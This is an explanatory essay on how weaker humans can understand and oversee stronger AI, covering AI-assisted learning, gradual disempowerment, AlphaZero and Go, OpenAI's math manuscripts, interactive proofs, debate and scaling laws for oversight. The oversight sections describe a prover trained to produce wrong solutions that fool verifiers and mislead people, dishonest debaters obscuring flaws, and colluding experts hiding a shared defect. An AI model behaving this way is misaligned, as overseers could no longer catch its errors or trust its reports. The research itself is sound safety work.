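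Most of these experiments were short, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but within six months their exam scores had fallen by 20%. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams. However, the students chose when to start using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that some may have started after their parents left to work elsewhere, which could have lowered their scores anyway, though this is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

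Homework is also an unusual project because the teacher and the student may have different aims. The teacher sets it as an activity, but a student who wants a free evening may care only about the result. An AI that does the homework contributes to that student's project but defeats the teacher's.

### What people would want if they knew more

A helper can act on what a person says, what she means, or what she would want if she knew more. In his essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a version of the third for a superintelligence. The superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would be guided by the wishes they then agreed on.

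Suppose the crossword solver asks for the answer to seven down. A helper that follows her literal request tells her the answer. One that acts on what she means gives her a hint, because it knows she wants to solve the puzzle herself. A third helper, trying to serve what she would want if she knew more, might imagine her with all its own knowledge. She would then know every answer and have no wish to solve the puzzle, so the helper might conclude that she would be better off without the puzzle.

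A defender of idealised wishes could reply that the helper should instead ask what the better-informed woman would want for her actual self, who doesn't know the answers. The better-informed woman might well want her actual self to get a hint. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of a person's good along these lines in the 1980s.

But the imagined woman also knows everything else the real one could do with the evening, and she might decide that learning Italian would be more rewarding. If the helper then hides the crossword and brings out an Italian grammar book, it may be right about what is good for the solver, but it isn't contributing to any project she has. This risk is greater with a much stronger helper, because the more knowledge it gives the imagined woman, the less she may have in common with the real one.

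The helper could avoid this by offering the idealised wish as advice. It can suggest Italian, and she can say no. But there isn't always time to ask. If she is about to take the wrong medicine, the helper should stop her, because she already wants to be well and has only mistaken one bottle for another. Stopping her corrects a mistake about the means without changing her project, whereas replacing the crossword with Italian would change the project.

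### Many small handovers

An AI helper could do only what a town asks and still leave the town unable to govern itself. Suppose the council makes 200 decisions a year, and every year it hands the AI a tenth of the decisions it still makes. No single handover matters much, but after ten years the council makes about 70 decisions a year, and after twenty years about 24. By then few people in the town know how to draft a rule, so the next handover looks even more sensible.

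*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument about whole societies. They think people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any hostile AI or sudden leap in its abilities, and that this could end in catastrophe. One reason they give is that these systems have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. If AI could do all this work, governments and firms would have less reason to care what people want, even if elections continued. Firms would also find it difficult to resist replacing people with AI, because a firm that kept people in charge might lose out to one that didn't.

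At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment after a request to produce more code, even though the request didn't call for less checking. This is an example of people gradually losing influence without choosing to give it up, though on a far smaller scale than a society losing control of its government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI, or an economic crisis might cut off its funding, while people still had enough influence to change course.

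Another objection is that people would have very capable AI on their side. An assistant loyal to the residents could warn them that their council was turning into a formality. But every town might understand the danger and still hand over its decisions for fear of falling behind its neighbours. Capable assistants could also help the towns negotiate an agreement to hold back, so a lot depends on whether the towns could trust each other to keep it.

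### Counting the options that remain

A helper might protect people's influence without knowing what they want to use it for. *AvE* (2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much she can affect her surroundings. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain outcome, it is:

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable future states that the person can reach)

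If a villager can reach four places before dark, her empowerment is 2 bits. If a bridge lets her reach eight, it rises to 3 bits. The engineer doesn't have to find out which of the eight she wants to visit, so this approach avoids some of the difficulty of inferring her aim. Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computing power, so *AvE* also offers a simpler substitute and reports success in helping real users whose goals the assistant didn't know.

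The result depends on which states count as different. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 possible settings, so installing the panel could add 10 bits, while the bridge adds only 1. To prefer the bridge, the engineer has to assume that the villager cares more about where she can go than about her lights. The engineer therefore still needs to know something about what she wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

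People also give up options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a newer method and tests it only on simulated people, warns that increasing someone's empowerment may conflict with a goal that limits what else she can do. Someone who marries or spends ten years learning the piano gives up many other options, and an assistant that maximised her options might try to talk her out of it. The paper also notes that reversing the objective, to make an agent that minimises a person's options, would be trivial.

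Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that when an assistant increases its user's empowerment, it can reduce a bystander's. For example, the engineer might clear one farmer's path by rolling a boulder onto her neighbour's. An AI that gave a town council as many options as possible might do so by taking options away from the residents.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on who does the work. A machine that fills in any crossword on request lets its owner produce more completed grids, even though it's useless to someone who wants to solve them. Similarly, a town with an obedient AI may have a huge range of options but lose nearly all of them if the AI breaks down.

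It would be better to count the options people would still have without the helper. The exam in Turkey was a test of this kind. Bastani and colleagues also mention that American aviation regulators have recommended that pilots use the autopilot less, so they can still fly safely when it fails. A town could similarly write one in ten of its rules without AI. Some of those rules would probably be worse, but the town would find out whether it could still write them.

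## What a weaker mind can understand of a stronger one's work

A town council has to understand something about an AI's drafts to reject the bad ones, but it doesn't necessarily have to understand how the AI arrived at them. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can't guess a grandmaster's next move against a beginner, but can safely bet that the grandmaster will win.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

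Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, names a principle after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Its article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted it would make in your position. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict every move.

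You may still predict some moves. Even a beginner can see that Deep Blue will recapture in an exchange of queens. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly. An agent can also be hard to predict without being strong. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches options that people find hard to handle.

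A novice can predict that Deep Blue will win because she knows its goal and knows that it plays well. A thought experiment from Arbital shows how this differs from predicting its moves. You write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but you expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

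This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the agent wants. Villagers who know that their engineer wants a safe bridge can take a strange beam as a sign that the engineer has thought of something they haven't. If the engineer wants something else, a strange beam should worry them more if the engineer is brilliant than if the engineer is mediocre.

A weaker agent may also follow the reasons for an action once it has seen the action, or use the idea behind it somewhere new. The villagers might not guess that the bridge will have diagonal braces, but they can follow the reason if the engineer shows them that a triangle holds its shape better than a square. They might then use the same idea to brace a sagging gate. A weaker agent can also use a result without following the reasons for it, as the number theorist Dongryul Kim did with OpenAI's proof about the Hodge conjecture.

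### Plans that look wrong

Vinge's principle concerns moves that the weaker agent hasn't seen yet. *Strong uncontainability* makes the stronger claim that some agents can find plans a weaker agent wouldn't recognise as good even after seeing them in full. Its example is a man in the tenth century who is asked how to cool a house. He might suggest building it somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. If someone showed him the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to work, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

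The definition covers plans you wouldn't expect to work *without being told further background facts*, so such a plan may still be explainable. The tenth-century householder could learn the physics, and even without it he can notice that the room has become cooler. But he can notice this only after someone has built the machine, whereas villagers would like to know whether a bridge is safe before their children cross it.

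One reason to expect such plans is that people in the tenth century, who were biologically the same as us, couldn't have recognised many of ours. It would be surprising if we were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Another reason is that human psychology is complicated, and people keep finding unexpected ways to exploit it. But we know some domains well enough to rule things out. Even an arbitrarily intelligent chemist couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, so we can reject any plan that relies on doing so, even if we don't understand the rest of it.

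*Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence could do things that nobody could explain to us even after we saw them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

### Whether some ideas are closed to us

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a computer with a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold in their ability to create explanations. On this view, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with paper and computers.

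Another argument is that work nobody else could ever follow isn't an achievement of intelligence. On this view, a mathematician whose proof would baffle every other mathematician, even with unlimited time and all the background knowledge, has failed to communicate a proof rather than produced a superior one. But someone can discover something without being able to teach it. If an engineer's bridges always stood where everyone else's collapsed, we would have good evidence that the engineer knew something, even if they could never explain it to us.

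The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there may be things we can't understand. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp things a monkey can't. McGinn thinks that whatever property of the brain explains consciousness is closed to us.

Deutsch could reply that monkeys can't write anything down or ask what a word means, so they never crossed the threshold. The dispute is then whether language and mathematics gave people a fully general ability to understand things or only a greater one than monkeys have. Evidence is hard to find because an idea we could never understand would look much like one that nobody had explained well yet. The best evidence of such a limit might be an idea that a stronger agent could teach to many differently built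 minds but not to any person, even after years of patient attempts.

Even if Deutsch is right, people may not have enough time. A commenter on *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At ten seconds a position, a person would need more than 11,000 years to work out one move, and she still might have no idea why it was good.

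A proof of ten million lines would take one person over three years to read at ten seconds a line, without sleep. A hundred mathematicians could divide it up and finish in twelve days, but each would have read only 1% of it. Something like this has already happened without AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and runs to more than 10,000 journal pages.

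A proof's length can make it seem harder to understand than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* mentions an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result. The version in Lean, the proof-checking language, had to prove that result from first principles because Lean's library didn't include it. A mathematician who already knows the result needs to read only the 18 pages.

But some truths may not have a short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of these positions take more than 500 moves to win. Anyone with the results can look up the right move at each step, but even strong players struggle to find a plan in such a sequence.

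### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside it for ideas that people didn't have, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters who were current or former world champions.

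AlphaZero's neural network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction, v, in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line it considered worse. They then looked for a simple direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

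minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t steps of the preferred and worse lines, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. If the plan avoids something instead of bringing it about, the inequality reverses.

This produced many candidates, some useless or already familiar to people. To see whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested that version on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

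Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
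| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first made a seemingly wasted move, bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing. Commenting on other positions, the grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" but hard to spot.

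The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that fit the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. Even so, the gain could be about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't just luck.

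What the grandmasters learned is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have learned only to look for strange moves, though players this strong routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, it learned much more from concept positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no similar comparison for the grandmasters.

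Schut and colleagues also say it isn't immediately clear exactly what the positions illustrating a concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to use ideas that nobody can yet fully put into words.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) concluded that humans can ultimately grasp AlphaZero's knowledge. The experiment supports this for a few concepts, which Schut and colleagues had chosen partly because a weaker program could learn them. The concepts they discarded don't show that some of its knowledge is beyond humans, because the filters may have removed useless concepts as well as ones that were too hard.

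### What Go players learned

Professional Go players provide evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning with the chances if the player had followed the program's choice.

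The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that hadn't occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

A natural experiment suggests that the programs, rather than other changes in Go over those years, caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a study of Korean players who had no access to a superhuman program during their army service. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program based on the new technology came out in 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players.

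The timing suggests that players improved when they could enter their own positions into a program and see which continuations it preferred, and that watching AlphaGo win wasn't enough. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise finds that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and his colleagues reject the idea that players just memorised the programs' moves, arguing that the programs improved players' reasoning and encouraged them to innovate. The increase in new moves doesn't rule out memorisation, because a player can memorise a program's move at home and be the first to use it in a professional game. A better test would be how well players do in positions that neither they nor their opponents have studied.

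### What a machine-checked proof gives its reader

Go players can ask a program about any position and see within seconds which move it prefers, but mathematicians who want to learn from AI in 2026 mostly have to read its proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, which it says contain results on hundreds of open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean.

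A reader who can't follow any step of a Lean proof can still learn that the theorem is true without trusting the author. She has to trust that Lean's small checking program works and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

Someone who relies on Lean to check a proof still has to understand the theorem itself. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, which saves users from proving at every step that they aren't dividing by zero. A theorem that involves division can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean from the same formula in a textbook. Checking the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

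She also can't learn from the check which idea made the proof work or where else she could use it. Similarly, an engineer's certificate that a bridge will carry five tonnes lets the villagers cross safely but doesn't help them build the next bridge. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that independent mathematicians still have to assess a verified result's assumptions and importance. The accompanying paper may not explain the verified proof at all, as Anders Hansen's team found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports.

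### Reading the 722 manuscripts

If one mathematician needed a week to read each manuscript properly, all 722 would take nearly 14 years. Mathematicians can share the work, but few people know any one of these subjects well. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven of the 30 seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

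Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

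Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. These would be especially useful to people who can't follow the proofs, since they have to judge a proof partly by how reliable the model is on problems of that kind.

Readers disagree about how clear the manuscripts are. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI rubbish. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

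Mathematicians can sometimes judge a result's importance from its statement, without reading the proof. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis implies that none has real part greater than 1/2. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If Alpöge's later proof of the whole hypothesis is right, mathematicians can also be sure that this result is true without reading the manuscript.

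*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published before the 722 manuscripts, suggests that AI-generated proofs needn't be hard to follow. One of the ten advances concerned a problem in group theory. Andreas Thom, who had co-written an earlier paper on the subject, summarised the new argument for other mathematicians and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI also says that its AI-generated disproof of a conjecture about distances between points, released in May, has inspired further work. These cases show that people can sometimes understand and build on an AI's discovery within months. They don't show that every manuscript contains a simple idea, because OpenAI may have chosen results that were easier to explain.

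OpenAI has been more cautious with its claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it's correct before releasing it. This may keep an error from reaching other readers, but it also means that very few people can read the proof for now.

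### Training models to be clear

Developers can also train an AI to write answers that weaker readers find easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, solved school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Training rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on the wrong solutions too and became harder to fool.

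People with little time to read also became better at judging the honest solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a reader. But training the prover only to be correct made its solutions harder for people to check. The prover trained to be clear, though, gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only to be correct, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

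The game also produced provers that were good at misleading people. As the provers trained, people became worse at spotting the errors in the deliberately wrong solutions. So a solution can convince a weaker reader who hasn't understood it. Most educated adults could solve these problems with enough time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for ideas that are new to the reader.

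A developer could try to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for a weaker reader. This wouldn't make the first model less accurate, but the rewrite might leave out an essential step or give a different argument from the original.

It would be better to test explanations the way Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters, by giving readers a new problem and seeing whether they can solve it without help. A mathematician who has really understood one of OpenAI's manuscripts should be able to use its main idea to prove something that the manuscript doesn't prove.

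## How a weaker agent can check a stronger one

Someone who can't follow a proof may still be able to check it, as mathematicians do when they run a proof through the proof checker Lean. The villagers want a similar way to reject an unsound bridge design without becoming engineers. Researchers use *oversight* to mean judging an agent's work well enough to accept, reject or correct it, and *scalable oversight* for methods meant to keep working as the agent becomes more capable than its overseer.

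### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes by making sure that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, factorising 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only a few seconds. The difference is much larger for longer numbers. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to factorise a 600-digit product of two large primes, but a phone can multiply the primes almost instantly.

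In both cases the answer contains all the evidence the checker needs. This isn't true of a claim that something doesn't exist. If the engineer says no cheaper bridge would be safe, the villagers can't confirm this by inspecting the bridge it designed. But another engineer could refute the claim by producing a cheaper, safe design.

Checking a plan for the next fifty years may be no easier than making one. The villagers could wait to see whether the bridge lasts, but by then it would be too late to choose another design. Claims about hidden causes are also hard to check. Suppose the engineer says the old bridge fell because the river washed away the soil under one pier. A rotten beam might have left much the same wreckage, and the villagers would have to repeat most of the investigation to rule that out.

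AI models also seem better at checking answers than at producing them, at least in programming and logic puzzles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that could solve 60–74% of the problems correctly judged 76–91% of proposed answers. A model that approved every answer would have scored roughly 60–74%, so these models caught some errors, though they still missed many.

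Checking an answer can also require solving the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge whether the final answer to a maths problem was right. Finding a mistake in the working doesn't settle this, because the answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem itself.

### Catching a liar with random questions

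In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover may lie, but for some kinds of claim the verifier can catch it almost every time by asking follow-up questions that the prover can't predict.

Take the formula 3x + 5y + 2xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four possible values are 0, 3, 5 and 10, which add up to 18. Suppose the prover claims they add up to 20.

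1. The verifier asks for a formula that adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. The true formula is 8x + 5, which gives 5 and 13, or 18 in total. To support its claim, the prover has to give a false formula that adds up to 20, such as 10x + 5.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 75, whereas the true one gives 61. The prover now has to defend the claim that the original formula adds up to 75 when x is 7.
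3. The verifier asks for a formula that leaves y open. The true one is 19y + 21, which adds up to 61. The prover needs one that adds up to 75, such as 19y + 28.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 104. The verifier works out the original formula for x = 7 and y = 4, gets 97, and knows that the prover lied.

This works because two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula matches the true one for at most one number. The prover has to give its formula before the verifier picks a number, so it can't adapt the formula to the number. If the verifier picks at random from a thousand numbers, the prover has at most a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection in each round.

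Adding up the four numbers directly would have been quicker, but with 30 variables there are over a billion values, and the verifier still needs only 30 rounds and one calculation with the original formula. If no variable is squared and the verifier picks from a million numbers, a lying prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 0.003%. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that methods like this work for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

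Most questions people want to ask a stronger agent lack the structure that makes this kind of check possible. The verifier needs an exact claim about a formula and must be able to evaluate the formula at one point without help. The algebra must also ensure that one false total forces false values at almost every point the verifier might check. The question "Will this bridge serve the village well?" has no such formula. The engineer could lie about one pier and tell the truth about everything else, and a random question would probably miss the lie.

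### Debate

An opponent who knows where to look could do better than random questions. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems of similar ability argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person. Training would reward the system that convinces the judge. The central idea is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one engineer falsely says that a bridge is safe, the other can point to a single bolt that is too thin, and the villagers only have to measure that bolt.

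With perfect debaters, an idealised version of debate covers the same large class of problems as interactive proofs. Irving and his co-authors left open whether people would understand the debates well enough to judge them.

A dishonest debater can also give an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose the engineer gives a 100-step argument that a bridge will last a century, and one step is wrong. Its opponent may know from experience that such bridges don't last, but not which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The judge can't tell this opponent from a dishonest one objecting to a sound argument, because neither can point to a mistake.

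Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

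In a simplified version of the bridge example, the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 36.6% chance of being right, so the judge shouldn't accept it. The prover gains little by challenging one step, because showing that the step is certain raises the chance only to 37.0%.

Under certain assumptions, this method lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main one is that a true claim has some argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. A 100-step chain doesn't qualify, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises that of the whole argument from about 37% to 90%. An engineer whose sound argument is a long chain like this would have to find one less sensitive to such changes, which may not always exist.

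### Overseers in a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows. They treat it as a contest between an overseer and the agent it oversees, and give each a skill rating for that contest, as chess players have. The overseer's chance of success is:

success = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

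E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the agent it oversees. The overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding if the ratings are equal, and a 9.1% chance if its rating is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues also took a general rating for each model from a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at overseeing, or at escaping oversight, stays flat until a model is capable enough to attempt the task, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once there is nothing left to gain.

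When the overseen model was 400 general points ahead, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other tasks. The debate figure is higher largely because the judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, whereas guessing almost never succeeds in the other tasks.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. The table shows the case where the two kinds of skill rise at the same rate as general ability and the last model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer.

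| Steps in the chain | Neither side has a built-in advantage | Overseers have a 400-point advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

A chain of overseers does better than a single overseer only if the checker has a large enough built-in advantage. This means that the task favours the checker when both sides have the same general ability, as checking a sudoku does. Without an advantage, each overseer in a two-step chain has only a 24% chance of success, so two successes in a row are less likely than one success across the whole gap. For this gap, the overseers need an advantage of about 174 points before two steps do better than one. With a 400-point advantage, each overseer in a two-step chain has a 76% chance, and adding the second step helps, but adding a third doesn't.

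The calculation assumes the steps are independent. If all the models in the chain come from one developer and share a blind spot, the same mistake could get past every overseer. Engels and colleagues also warn that risk accumulates when even a reliable check is repeated many times. If each check has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, and a new system needs checking every month, there is a 50% chance of such a failure within 69 months.

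### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and another copy of the model agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the model that proposed the answer. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

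Debate raised the score in three of five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points, though one of these gains fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. It made no clear difference in the other two pairs. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and Pro solved 62.5%. It didn't clearly help gpt-oss-20B judge gpt-oss-120B, where the gap was only nine points.

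Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised what it had read. Because the conditions failed together, and in only two pairs, the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

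A single comment from the critic gave almost all the benefit. Further rounds of argument changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. The villagers might therefore get most of the value of a long debate by asking a second engineer to comment once on the design.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from debate. They compared it with a cooperative method, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer, whereas in the cooperative method the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

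| Who helped | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (judge alone) | 19.6% |
| Two experts in a debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts, separately | 57.0% |
| Two experts resolving their disagreement | 62.1% |
| No judge: the better expert alone | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two experts, which would have been right 50% of the time. Cooperation did better than debate, but on average the judge would have done better still by always trusting the stronger expert. The results also depended on which models were the experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, cooperation reached 67.6% accuracy, slightly above the better expert's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached only 56.5%, less than when the same two models advised the judge separately.

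Under the cooperative method, the judges hardly checked anything, and when the experts agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experts checked each other, and sometimes convinced each other of a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. If two engineers wanted to hide the same defect, the villagers would hear no disagreement that might reveal it.

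### People and AI as judges

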